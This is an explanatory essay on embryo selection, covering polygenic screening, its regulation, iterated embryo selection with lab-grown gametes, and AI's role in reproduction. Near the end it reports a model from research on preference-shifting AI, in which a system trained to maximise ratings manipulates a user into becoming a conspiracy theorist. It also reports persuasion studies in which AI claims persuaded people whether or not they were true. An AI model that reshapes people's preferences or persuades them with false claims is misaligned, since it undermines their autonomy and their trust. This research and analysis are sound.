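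Nucleus charged $5,999 when it launched its embryo service in June 2025. By May 2026 couples could pay as much as $50,000 for screening, plus thousands more for IVF, according to a report carried by the American public radio station WYSU (2026). Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, said in the report that polygenic scores were "not yet ready for prime time", especially for complicated traits like IQ. She also worried that parents might choose an embryo prone to a serious disease that the test had missed.

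The United States has no law specifically on embryo testing. ASRM's opinion is not binding, so companies may sell scores for intelligence as freely as scores for cancer. Ishii compares ten countries with large fertility industries and finds that the United States is the only one that clearly allows polygenic selection. It is unlawful in Britain, where the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses clinics, permits embryo testing for serious conditions that meet legal criteria. Polygenic scores do not meet them. Ishii thinks China, Japan, Spain, France, Germany, Italy and Australia probably do not permit polygenic selection either, because they limit embryo testing to purposes such as avoiding serious inherited disease. Italian law forbids "eugenic selection" of embryos, which Ishii takes to mean any use of the tests except avoiding severe genetic disease. Ishii thinks Russia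 might allow polygenic selection for some diseases.

The British ban applies to clinics in Britain, so it doesn't stop a patient from obtaining her embryos' genetic data and paying an American company to score it. British newspapers reported in late 2025 that some patients had done so. National laws on embryo testing are hard to enforce when a laboratory can send its results abroad as a computer file.

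### Who can complain about a bad score

A child chosen by a misleading score, like anyone else selected for birth, has no complaint about the selection, but could later complain about being pressured to live up to the score. Ishii expects some parents to apply this pressure and to neglect the schooling and encouragement the child would need to do well.

The parents can complain too. If an advertisement leads them to expect 14 points, they have paid for something the company cannot deliver. The woman may also have gone through extra rounds of egg retrieval to get more embryos to rank. ASRM also raises the possibility that a family that transfers its embryos in order of predicted health will come to see the younger children as less healthy. A younger brother could fairly object to being treated as the second choice, even though he was born only because his parents kept his embryo.

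### The effect on a population today

Selection changes a generation's average by the share of births to which it applies multiplied by the average gain per selected child. The breeder's equation also multiplies by heritability, which is unnecessary here because the predicted gain is already genetic. IVF accounted for about 2.8% of births in the United States in 2024. If all those couples had used a score as accurate as Nucleus claims, chosen from ten embryos on intelligence alone and had no failed transfers, the gain would have been 7.1 IQ points per selected child and 0.028 × 7.1 = 0.2 points for the whole generation.

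The actual effect is far smaller. With five embryos and half of transfers failing, the gain per child is about 3 points, and the generation's average would rise by less than 0.1 points even if every IVF couple took part. No public register counts how many couples buy polygenic scores. If one IVF couple in twenty bought them and all of those couples selected for intelligence, the average would rise by about 0.004 points, roughly a tenth of the effect estimated earlier for Singapore's payments to graduate mothers.

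Screening against disease would have a similarly small effect on the population. About 100,000 American children a year are born through IVF. If screening lowered the risk of type 1 diabetes by 0.12 percentage points for all of them, it would prevent about 120 of the roughly 12,000 cases expected among each year's births. This would matter a great deal to the families affected but would lower the national total by only 1%.

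If embryo selection added 7 IQ points per child, about one birth in seven would have to involve it to raise the population average by one point in a generation. That is five times the present share of IVF births. At a more realistic 3 points per child, it would take one birth in three. Fertile couples are unlikely to choose hormone injections and surgery over ordinary conception in such numbers. The gain per child is also limited because a couple can choose only among the embryos that one woman's eggs provide. Some researchers hope to overcome this limit by growing eggs from stem cells and repeating the selection over several generations of embryos.

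## Iterated embryo selection with gametes grown from stem cells

A couple at a fertility clinic have few embryos to choose from, and they can choose only once, because their child must grow up before another round of selection is possible. In vitro gametogenesis (IVG), the growing of eggs or sperm from stem cells in the laboratory, could remove both limits. Stem cells multiply in a dish, so a laboratory could in principle make hundreds of eggs from a sample of a woman's skin. It could also make eggs and sperm from an embryo a few days old, and so breed from it before any child is born. Iterated embryo selection (IES) is the proposal to select embryos, breed from them in this way, and repeat the cycle several times.

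### The breeding cycle

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, describe the cycle in four steps.

1. Test a batch of embryos and select those with the best genetic scores.
2. Take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which would mature in six months or less.
3. Fertilise the eggs of one selected embryo with the sperm of another to make a new batch.
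4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

A doctor would transfer an embryo to a woman's uterus only after the final round. Embryos in the earlier rounds would develop for no more than about a week.

Repeating the cycle achieves more than testing one very large batch, where each extra embryo adds less than the one before. Crossing two selected embryos combines favourable variants that no single embryo in the first batch had together. The average of the second batch is roughly the average of its two parents, and selection starts again from there.

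The idea came from cattle breeding. According to Gwern Branwen's *History of Iterated Embryo Selection*, the first full version appeared in a 1998 review by the animal geneticists Chris Haley and Peter Visscher, who called it "whizzogenetics". The name did not catch on, and the idea was almost forgotten. Carl Shulman had the same idea independently and described it in 2009 for an online forecasting tool run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The philosopher Robert Sparrow also developed it independently, publishing it as "in vitro eugenics" in 2013. Shulman's later paper with the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wider audience, and in 2018 livestock researchers proposed much the same method under the name "in vitro breeding".

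MIRI's *New Paper*, a 2013 notice about Shulman and Bostrom's work, explains that IES interested the institute because it might be one of the few ways to raise human intelligence enough to affect whether people learn to build safe AI before they build dangerous AI. MIRI could not tell whether the effect would be good or bad, since more intelligent people might be wiser but might also build powerful AI sooner.

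### Twenty to thirty generations in ten years

Sparrow (2013), in *In Vitro Eugenics*, estimates the length of a generation by adding up its steps. Sperm take about 70 days to form in the body, and he thinks a laboratory might need as few as 35. Eggs take about six months, though he hopes this could be shortened too. It takes another 7 days to fertilise the egg and grow the embryo until stem cells can be taken. Turning those cells into a colony large enough to produce the next eggs and sperm would take at least 28 days, or several months if researchers wanted a stable, well-understood line. They could read the embryos' DNA while the colony grew, so testing need not add time, but deciding which lines to cross might.

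Sparrow settles on an estimate of four to six months per generation, which allows two or three generations a year and 20 to 30 in a ten-year programme. Ordinary families would take 500 to 900 years to produce as many generations.

The estimate depends mostly on how fast the eggs grow. If they grew no faster in a dish than in the body, a cycle would last about seven months and ten years would allow 17 generations. If they grew as fast as Sparrow hopes sperm can, a cycle would last 70 days and ten years would allow about 50. Either way, a determined laboratory could complete in a decade as many generations of selection as would take a eugenic government centuries, longer than any such government could have kept it up.

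### Shulman and Bostrom's table of gains

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how far each kind of selection could raise IQ above that of a randomly chosen embryo.

| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Five rounds of best of 10 | less than 65 |
| Ten rounds of best of 10 | less than 130 |

The first four rows follow from the formula for choosing among a clinic's embryos. Shulman and Bostrom assume that the predictable part of IQ varies among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. For ten embryos, that gives 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, calls this figure of 7.5 conservative, because siblings' IQs typically vary by 7 to 11 points.

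A spread of 7.5 points is a cautious estimate of how much siblings differ in IQ, but a generous estimate of how much a genetic score can predict. It requires a score that explains half the variance in IQ. Nucleus claims 19%, which would reduce the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos to 7.1 points.

The last two rows are upper limits because Shulman and Bostrom expected diminishing returns. Both limits work out to 13 points per round, slightly more than the 11.5 points for a single round. People who quote the paper often drop the "less than" and treat 130 points as a forecast.

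### How the variation runs out

Selection works only if embryos differ genetically, and a breeding programme that starts with few people soon loses much of that variation. Suppose a laboratory starts with one couple, makes ten embryos in each round, and crosses the best two. From the second round on, it is crossing siblings. Their offspring increasingly carry two identical copies of the same stretch of DNA, and a parent with identical copies passes on the same version in every egg or sperm. By the tenth round, the variance among embryos has fallen to about 17% of its original level.

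Even if the spread is 7.5 points, as Shulman and Bostrom assume, this programme would gain about 67 points in ten rounds. Using two embryos as parents accounts for part of the shortfall, because the second best scores lower than the best. Inbreeding accounts for most of the rest, and it also pairs up the harmful recessive variants that most people carry.

More donors would solve this problem. To complete ten rounds without crossing relatives, a laboratory needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 unrelated donors. They form 512 pairs in the first round. The best embryo from each pair goes on to the next round, so there are 256 pairs in the second round and one in the tenth. At ten embryos a pair, the laboratory would make and test 10,230 embryos. The gain could then approach 10 × 11.5 = 115 points, if nothing else went wrong. Sparrow suggests adding new donors partway through, but each average donor added would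 lower the average of the next batch.

Another effect reduces the gain even in a large programme. Selected parents resemble one another more than a random group would, which reduces genetic variance. The geneticist Michael Bulmer calculates in *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability* that, when genes are inherited independently, half of the loss in variance carries over to the next generation, and each new round of selection removes more. The loss is in the differences between families, so it matters most to a laboratory that picks the best embryos from the whole batch rather than the best from each family.

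Genes are also not inherited independently, because chromosomes exchange only a few dozen segments across the whole genome each time the body makes an egg or sperm. A helpful variant therefore tends to be inherited with any harmful variants near it, and selection usually acts on the whole stretch at once. Geneticists had expected this to reduce long-term gains modestly, but *Singular effect of linkage on long term genetic gain* (2024) finds that in a mathematical model of repeated selection, the gain per generation shrinks towards zero. It shrinks slowly enough that the total still grows without limit, but only because the model assumes infinitely many genes of tiny effect. Real genomes have a finite number, so the total gain also has a ceiling.

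### Scores that nobody can check

Most of the variants in a polygenic score do not affect the trait but are markers that people usually inherit together with a nearby variant that does. The two may be separated in any generation. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 per generation, 98% of the pairs are still together after 20 generations, but if it is 1 in 20, only 36% are. A score would therefore stay fairly accurate through a breeding programme only if it relied on close markers.

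Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* considers this loss unimportant for ordinary embryo selection, because researchers will keep updating the scores with new studies. That is reasonable when the children grow up and can take tests, but it fails for IES, where 20 generations may pass in the laboratory before anyone is born whose intelligence could be measured. Researchers would select the last batch using effects estimated from people 20 generations back. Errors in those estimates would also accumulate, because selection would favour wrongly scored variants in every round.

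The calculations also assume that the effects of genetic variants add up, however many favourable ones an embryo has. Some evidence supports this within the range of living people. In 2018 geneticists found that an extraordinarily tall basketball player had a genetic score for height more than four standard deviations above average, roughly as his height would suggest. But a gain of 130 points would put an average embryo at 230, almost nine standard deviations above the mean. If IQ follows a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10¹⁷ would score that high, and no such person has ever lived. IQ tests are scaled by comparing people with one another, so it is unclear what a score of 230 would mean.

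Shulman himself warned against the largest extrapolations. In *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, a LessWrong discussion, he responded to the physicist Stephen Hsu's speculation that breeding might add 30 to 40 standard deviations to intelligence. Shulman pointed out that the genetic effects that add up have a standard deviation nearer to 10 IQ points than 15. He also noted that the effects of many variants seem to add up only because the variants are rare. Almost everyone who has one has a single copy, so researchers know little about the effect of two copies, which may be less than double.

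His other objection concerned the comparison with farm animals. Breeders have transformed cows and chickens by increasing traits, such as milk yield, that would have been a handicap in the wild. Natural selection probably favoured intelligence more than high milk yields, so fewer easy improvements in intelligence are likely to remain. Shulman still expected some, for instance from variants that make the brain use more energy than our ancestors could spare.

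### Smaller estimates for ten rounds

Branwen estimates that one round of selection among ten embryos could gain at most about 9 IQ points, less than Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5, and that the best polygenic score available in 2016 would have gained only about 3. For IES, he predicts gains of many standard deviations after perhaps a dozen generations, at a cost of between $1 million and $100 million. He is more cautious about how strictly to select in each round, because selecting too strictly loses useful variants and selecting too loosely makes the programme take longer.

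Gusev's essay on The Infinitesimal gives a lower starting figure. Gusev calculates that, even with an ideal version of current scores, the best of ten embryos would gain 6 IQ points, or about 10 months of schooling if parents selected for education instead. The table below applies the ten-round calculations above to each starting figure.

| Gain from one round of best of 10 | Ten rounds, 1,024 donors | Ten rounds, one couple |
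|---|---|---|
| 11.5 points (Shulman and Bostrom) | 115 | 67 |
| 9 points (Branwen) | 90 | 52 |
| 7.1 points (Nucleus's claimed score) | 71 | 41 |
| 6 points (Gusev) | 60 | 35 |

These figures are still too high, because they leave out linkage, errors in the scores, and genetic effects that don't simply add up. Nobody has the data to estimate how much to subtract. A gain of two standard deviations, or 30 points, seems plausible for a well-run programme if the biology works, and it would exceed anything a clinic could offer with a single round of selection. The larger totals extrapolate to people unlike any on whom the scores were tested.

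### Eggs and sperm from stem cells in 2026

In mice, most of the cycle already works. Katsuhiko Hayashi, Mitinori Saitou and colleagues in Japan turned mouse stem cells into early germ cells, the cells from which eggs and sperm develop. Pups were born from the resulting sperm in 2011 and from the eggs in 2012, although the cells had to spend part of their development in living mice. In 2016 Hayashi's group grew eggs entirely in a dish and derived new stem cells from them, completing the female half of the cycle. Only about 3.5% of the transferred embryos became pups. In 2023 the group made eggs from the cells of male mice, and 7 of 630 embryos led to a birth.

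The mouse eggs developed among ovarian cells taken from mouse fetuses, and researchers have no comparable supply of human tissue. In 2021 the same group made the supporting cells from mouse stem cells too, which suggests a way to do without fetal tissue.

Researchers have not gotten nearly as far with human cells. In 2018 Saitou's group in Kyoto grew human stem cells into the precursors of eggs, using mouse ovarian cells as support. This took about four months and stopped well short of a mature egg, so Sparrow's estimate of four to six months for a whole generation looks optimistic. In 2024 the Kyoto group took the next step without mouse cells and multiplied the precursors more than ten-billionfold. The cells also lost most of the chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active, as germ cells do in the body.

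Any later stage requires meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes. In 2025 a Harvard group induced human stem cells to begin meiosis, but the cells did not complete it. By the end of that year nobody had published a method for growing human stem cells into an egg or sperm ready for fertilisation, and no child has been born from such a gamete.

A team at Oregon Health & Science University led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov used a different method that avoids stem cells. In a paper in *Nature Communications* in September 2025, they removed the DNA from donated human eggs and put in the nucleus of a skin cell. The egg then discarded about half of the skin cell's 46 chromosomes, much as a normal egg does before fertilisation. The team made 82 eggs this way and fertilised them with sperm. About 9% of the embryos reached the stage at which a clinic would transfer them, and the team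 did not grow them further.

None of the embryos would have made a healthy child. The eggs discarded chromosomes at random instead of keeping one from each pair, so the embryos had the wrong combinations. The chromosomes also had not exchanged segments, which meant selection could only choose between whole chromosomes. Even a perfected version would be of little use for IES. It would not supply embryos by the hundred, because each new egg uses up a donated one, though it might help a woman who has no eggs of her own to have a genetically related child.

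EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033, from the prediction website Metaculus, for the first birth from a gamete grown from stem cells. IES would have to wait longer, because it needs the process to work many times in succession. According to Sparrow, the main risk in repeating it is that small errors in the chemical marks on DNA, which might do no harm in one generation, could build up over several until the cells could no longer make eggs or the embryos were no longer safe to use. The body resets most of these marks when it makes eggs and sperm, which might correct some errors. Laboratories would also have to learn to check the marks before using IVG for infertile couples, and the same checks could remove bad lines from a breeding programme.

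### A small share of births

IES would be expensive to develop, but Shulman and Bostrom note that once a laboratory had produced a line of highly selected embryos, it could spread the cost over a large number of children. Women would need only the embryo transfer, not egg retrieval, because the eggs would come from the laboratory. Uptake could therefore rise higher than it can for today's polygenic screening. If each child gained 30 points, using IES for one birth in 30 would raise a generation's average by one point.

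The effect would appear much sooner among the highest scorers. Branwen predicts that choosing once among hundreds of laboratory-made embryos could gain one or two standard deviations, and that if only today's IVF patients selected this way for intelligence, their children would dominate the next generation's elite positions. The claim holds only at the upper end of that range. If the 2.8% of American children born through IVF averaged 15 points more than others, they would make up about a third of people with an IQ above 145. If they averaged 30 points more, they would make up about three quarters, although the generation's average would rise by less than one point. IES could produce the same imbalance with a similar share of births.

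Public opinion may keep uptake low. EA Forum reports surveys in which between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reply that similarly few people approved of IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose quickly. The comparison may not hold, because IVF gave infertile couples a child of their own, while a child born through IES might not be genetically related to them.

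### Breeding without choosing anyone's partner

Eugenic governments had to influence adults, by sterilising them, paying them or introducing them to each other. Sparrow points out that in vitro eugenics would let scientists use every technique of selective breeding without persuading anyone to choose a particular partner or violating anyone's reproductive liberty. The "parents" in each cross are embryos. If those embryos are not yet people, nobody has been forced to do anything, and nobody could make a complaint like the one Japan's Supreme Court upheld for people the state had sterilised.

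The people who do exist could still have complaints. Sparrow suggests starting the programme with cells from many people with desirable traits. Skin cells are easy to obtain, so a laboratory could use someone's cells without permission and give them descendants they never agreed to. The programme also destroys thousands of embryos, so anyone who thinks an early embryo is a person will object to it more strongly than to IVF. Many countries forbid creating embryos for research. Sparrow expects these bans to weaken, because scientists will have to make and examine test embryos before infertile couples can safely use IVG. Weaker bans would also make it easier to develop iterated embryo selection, which most infertile people never asked for.

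### Children without genetic parents

A child born through IES would be, in Sparrow's phrase, "orphaned at conception". The egg and sperm would come from embryos that never grew up, so no person, living or dead, would be the child's genetic mother or father. The nearest human ancestors would be the original cell donors, and the link to each of them would weaken as more rounds and donors were added. In the programme with 1,024 donors, each would contribute on average less than a thousandth of the child's DNA.

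This conflicts with the reason most people give for wanting advanced fertility treatment. Sparrow argues that because anyone can become a parent by adopting a child or using a donor, more elaborate methods are justified by the importance people attach to having genetic children. IVG serves that wish but IES doesn't, so enhancement is the only justification for IES.

A couple could be more closely related to the child if they accepted a smaller gain from selection. They could create one embryo from the father and the selected line, create another from the mother and the same line, and then cross the two to produce their child. The child would get a quarter of its DNA from each of them, as a grandchild does, and on average half of the line's advantage. If the couple instead bred only from their own cells, all the child's DNA would come from them, but after several rounds of crossing siblings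 the child would be dangerously inbred.

Sparrow uses the case to test the philosopher Julian Savulescu's argument that parents have a moral reason to have the best child they can. Savulescu limits this to children who are genetically their own, which Sparrow finds unprincipled. If the reason is the welfare of the future child, it applies just as much to an unrelated embryo with better prospects, so supporters of the argument should tell parents to prefer embryos bred in the laboratory. Few parents would accept that, which suggests that people do not usually have children in order to produce the best possible person.

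It is hard to predict how the children would feel. Sparrow cites evidence that children conceived with donor sperm do well when their social parents love them, and thinks it might be better to have no genetic parents than to know that your genetic parents abandoned you. David Velleman argues against creating children who will be cut off from their genetic relatives, and his argument would apply to IES as well as to anonymous donation. IES children would also have an unusual number of relatives their own age. Shulman and Bostrom note that the children would be more closely related to one another than to their parents, and if a laboratory sold one line to thousands of families, two of the children might meet as adults and have children together without knowing they were related.

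### How safe the first birth would have to be

Nobody could be sure that the method was safe before the first child was born. Sparrow gives three reasons why this may not rule it out. Every new reproductive technology has faced the same uncertainty, including IVF, whose oldest children have not yet lived out their lives. Ordinary conception is risky too. He also mentions a more controversial argument, based on the non-identity problem, that a child whose life is worth living could not claim that the technology had harmed them, because they would not otherwise have existed. He suggests on this basis that it could be ethical to proceed once tests on animals and embryos showed that a child would have a reasonable chance of a reasonable quality of life.

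The comparison with IVF is weaker than it looks. The first IVF patients accepted unknown risks because they had no other way to have a child of their own. A couple considering IES could conceive normally, or use a donor embryo if they were infertile, so the extra risk would gain them only a higher predicted score. If faulty marks on the embryo's DNA caused a dangerous pregnancy, the woman would also have a complaint that the non-identity argument does not answer.

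It also does not cover every complaint the child might have. If a technician damaged the final embryo by keeping it in a poor culture medium, the person who grew from it could complain just as a child harmed by a gene edit can. Many of the errors Sparrow worries about could be of this kind, since they affect how genes are switched on and off rather than which genes the child has.

The number of children who could be affected strengthens the case for caution. A couple who choose a bad embryo affect one child, but a laboratory that sells thousands of embryos from one line repeats any hidden defect in all of them, and a defect that appears only in middle age would be discovered after the whole group had grown up. This is an impersonal reason to start with very few births and follow those children for decades before allowing more, even if every child had a life worth living. Sparrow concedes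 that the only way to learn whether a genome gives a child enhanced abilities is to bring the child into existence and study them over a lifetime. IES could produce the next 20 generations of embryos by the time the first child turns ten.

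## AI systems that influence who is born

Nobody has yet taken human embryos through even one laboratory generation, but software already has a small influence on who is born. In many fertility clinics an algorithm grades embryos, and Tokyo's government runs a matchmaking service that uses AI to suggest partners. Neither aims to change the inherited traits of the next generation, but both show how software could influence reproduction through recommendations that people are free to ignore.

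### Algorithms that grade embryos

Clinics that don't use genetic scores rely on an embryologist to grade how far each embryo has developed and how good its cells look. Deep-learning software can do the same job from video. *Predictive Ability of an Objective and Time-Saving Blastocyst Scoring Model* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one widely studied program, iDAScore. Its developers trained it on recordings of about 98,600 embryos to distinguish those that had led to a fetal heartbeat from those that had not. For a new embryo, the program takes 128 images from a camera in the incubator, one for each hour of growth, and turns them into a score from 1 to 9.9. The score estimates only the chance of a fetal heartbeat. The program reads no DNA, so it doesn't predict the child's health or abilities.

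Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, compared the iDAScore software with embryologists in a randomised trial of 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. Some of the researchers worked for Vitrolife, the company that makes the software. The trial aimed to show that the software was at most 5 percentage points worse than embryologists at producing a pregnancy. The pregnancy rate was 46.5% when the software chose the embryo and 48.2% when embryologists did. Allowing for chance, the true difference could lie between 7.7 points in the embryologists' favour and 4.3 in the software's, so the trial did not rule out a gap larger than 5 points. Illingworth and colleagues estimate that a trial would need about 7,800 patients to settle so small a difference. The software cut the average evaluation time from nearly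 three and a half minutes to 21 seconds.

The later LOTUS trial, which tested a different program, had a better result. According to Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, it included 442 patients at seven American clinics and met its target of showing that the software was not meaningfully worse. Its researchers have presented it at a conference, but it has not yet been peer reviewed. *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* compared a third program with 20 embryologists on 1,681 pairs of embryos, where one embryo in each pair had succeeded. The program picked the successful embryo 70.1% of the time, compared with 64.2% to 68.9% for the embryologists. On this evidence, the programs are about as good as trained people and much faster.

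Clinics are adopting AI without waiting for stronger evidence. Chang reports that the share of IVF professionals who use AI for any purpose rose from 24.8% in 2022 to 53.2% in 2025. The FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared its first machine-learning tool for assessing embryos in September 2025 and a grading program called Embryo Predict in May 2026.

In the Illingworth trial, the software and the standard method chose the same embryo for 65.8% of the patients in the software group. For the other third, a different embryo was transferred first, and if that transfer succeeded, a different child was born. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* notes that ranking changes only the order of transfer, so a patient who uses all her embryos has the same children under either method. Most couples stop when they have the family they want, so the order can decide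 which of their possible children are born.

### More boys among the best-graded embryos

An algorithm trained only to predict a fetal heartbeat may still favour one sex. Ma and colleagues looked at 6,291 past transfers of single frozen embryos at a hospital in Wuhan and scored each embryo with one such algorithm, iDAScore. Boys made up 48.2% of the babies from the lowest-scoring group and 61.2% of those from the highest-scoring group, where there were about 158 boys for every 100 girls. A likely reason is that male embryos divide slightly faster. Female embryos shut down one of their two X chromosomes, which may use energy and slow them down, so a program that gives higher scores for quick, regular growth will tend to score males higher.

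Human grading has the same effect. The Wuhan doctors had chosen embryos by appearance, without the software, and 54.3% of all the babies were boys. *Factors affecting male-to-female ratio at birth in frozen-thawed embryo transfer cycles* gives the natural share as 51.2%, from a study of more than 800,000 Danish births. The Wuhan share equals 119 boys for every 100 girls, close to China's national ratio at its peak, but without sex-selective abortion. *Effect of development speed and quality of blastocyst on singleton birthweight* compared embryos that had reached the transfer stage on the same day. Among those that reached it on day five, boys made up 58.8% of births from good-quality embryos and 49.0% of births from the rest. Among those that took until day six, the shares were 53.9% and 36.0%.

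Only the randomised trial directly tested whether software produces a larger sex imbalance than human grading, and its results do not suggest that it does. Boys were 53.5% of the babies in the software group and 58.6% in the human-grading group. With only about 440 births across both groups, the difference could easily be chance, and the trial could have missed a real shift of a few points in either direction.

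The effect on a whole country would be tiny. If the 2.8% of American babies born through IVF had the Wuhan ratio and the rest had the Danish one, there would be about 105.3 boys for every 100 girls instead of 104.9. The example still matters because nobody in these clinics asked for sons. The embryologists and programmers wanted pregnancies, but their method of grading embryos also led to more boys.

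### Tokyo's matchmaking service

Tokyo's government launched its matchmaking service, TOKYO Enmusubi, in September 2024. According to NDTV's *Appy Marriages*, a survey had found that about 70% of people interested in marrying were doing nothing to find a partner. Qazinform's *Tokyo bets on AI to help more singles find love* describes how the service works. Applicants must live, work or study in Tokyo and prove their identity, income and single status. They pay 11,000 yen for two years and complete a values assessment. The AI then recommends partners by comparing each person's values with the qualities others are looking for. Couples arrange a first meeting through the system, without exchanging contact details, and staff give advice online.

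By 30 June 2026, about 36,000 people had applied, 16,000 had completed registration, 760 couples were in exclusive relationships and 265 had married. Several of the couples said the compatibility recommendation had encouraged them. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many would have married someone else in the meantime, or whether the AI's recommendations did better than random introductions between people who wanted to marry.

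Tokyo's AI matchmaking service accounts for a small share of the city's marriages. *Tokyo reverses baby bust with AI matchmaking and generous subsidies* (Sim, 2026) reports that Tokyo registered 79,481 marriages in 2025. At that rate, the service accounts for about one marriage in 500 since it opened. Marriages rose by 3,040 in 2025, and even if all 265 couples from the service had married that year, they would explain less than a tenth of the rise. Childcare subsidies and other causes must explain most of it, despite what the headline suggests. Commercial dating apps reach many more people. In one Japanese survey, a quarter of married respondents had met their spouse through an app.

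Yuriko Koike, the governor, told Sim that marrying and having children is "entirely a matter of individual choice". Her government pays for introductions but does not favour one kind of parent, unlike Singapore's scheme for graduates in the 1980s. Members must prove their income, which others might use to choose between them, but the service sets no genetic or educational goal. It changes who is born only by changing who meets. Singapore, which once ran a matchmaking agency for graduates, is now looking at this service, which is open to everyone, and its minister for family development discussed it with Koike in July 2026.

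A matching system could still alter a population without favouring anyone, because it determines who pairs with whom. Suppose it paired people who resemble each other on a trait with a heritability of 0.5, raising the correlation between partners by 0.1 across all couples. If all couples had the same number of children, the trait's average would not change. Its standard deviation would rise by about 0.6%, and the share of people more than 2 SD above the average would rise from 2.28% to 2.34%. A system can move the average only by influencing how many children people have or which embryo they use.

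### How much a conversation can change

Chatbots can influence decisions about reproduction by talking to people. The best evidence on how persuasive they are is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The paper covers four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the main ones, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The experiments were about policy and charity, so they show how persuasive chatbots can be but not how much they influence decisions about reproduction.

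The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points more than a chat on an unrelated subject did. Randomly chosen members of the public moved them by about 5 points, and champion debaters by about 8, or nearly 10 after eight hours of practice against the AI that had beaten them. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when slowed down. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

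When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation per person by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

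That pattern suggests that AI persuasion would affect some reproductive decisions more than others. A couple may choose an embryo in a few days, after one or two conversations, and they cannot reverse the choice once a child is born, so even an effect that fades within months could change which embryo they choose. Deciding to marry or have a child usually takes much longer, which leaves time for an argument to wear off and for relatives and friends to argue back. The effect may last longer, however, in someone who consults the same assistant every week than in someone who has a single 14-minute conversation. People presumably hold firmer views about their own children than about a policy they had rarely considered, which could make them harder to persuade.

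Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that companies decide which positions their models will and won't argue for, so influence could pass to whoever builds the systems, even if everyone has equal access to them. In a fertility clinic, the company that builds an AI adviser would similarly decide which traits it mentions first, or at all.

### Respecting people's boundaries

One proposal for keeping powerful AI safe is that it should respect people's boundaries by not acting on their bodies, minds or property without consent. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has developed the underlying idea in a series of posts. In the first, carried by the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022), he claims that the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory lack the concept of boundaries. He begins with living systems, each separated from its surroundings by a boundary, such as a person's skin.

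A boundary rule, which applies to each person separately, is attractive for AI safety because a system can follow it without knowing what people want. A surgeon can know not to operate without a patient's consent, even with no idea how the patient would like to spend the next ten years. Similarly, an AI that followed the rule would leave people free to refuse its help even if it misjudged everyone's welfare.

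The stated aim of the *«Boundaries» Sequence* is to trace a path from a gap in game theory, through problems in debates about effective altruism and gaps in approaches to AI alignment, to implications for existential risk. Its stated subjects do not include future people, and existential risk concerns whether there will be such people rather than who they will be.

It would be hard to extend the idea of boundaries to people not yet conceived. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* uses game theory to argue that it makes sense for boundaries to last, and its example is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of why people want an intact sense of free will. Such arguments work best when each party can gain from the other's restraint, and someone who will be conceived in 2050 has no restraint to offer now. If an embryo already had a boundary because it is a living system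 with an outer layer, discarding it would breach that boundary regardless of the reason. This would make ordinary IVF wrong too, and would provide no specific objection to a clinic or company that selects embryos for its own purposes.

The rule is much more useful when applied to existing people, particularly the part about the mind. It would forbid an adviser from deceiving a couple or exploiting their fears to get them to agree. It is difficult to decide where advice ends and interference begins, and AI systems that learn from people's reactions make this harder.

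### Systems that change the preferences they serve

Most methods of training AI treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems that can change those preferences. In their model, a person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs, moods and wants, determines the score for each of the system's actions. Those actions affect both the world and the person's next state.

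In their simplest example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone. Bob at first rates this material −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it +100. If the system is trained to maximize the total of the ratings Bob gives at each moment, showing him the material scores higher than leaving him alone from the third showing onwards. The system therefore converts him, though it was trained only to please him, and Bob ends up satisfied with a result he would have rejected at the beginning.

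Carroll and colleagues show that the obvious correction, judging everything by the person's initial preferences, can trap people. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one. They compare eight definitions of what it would mean for a system to serve someone whose preferences change, and find a flaw in each. Some reward influence that most people would object to, and others are so cautious that in many situations the system may do nothing. They still see some reason for optimism, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

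Carroll and colleagues discuss people who already exist. In another of their examples, adapted from Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he took it up. A conscientious adviser can at least weigh his present wishes against his future ones. A person who has yet to be conceived has no earlier wishes to consult. Whichever embryo the parents use, the resulting person will judge the choice by preferences that the choice partly shaped.

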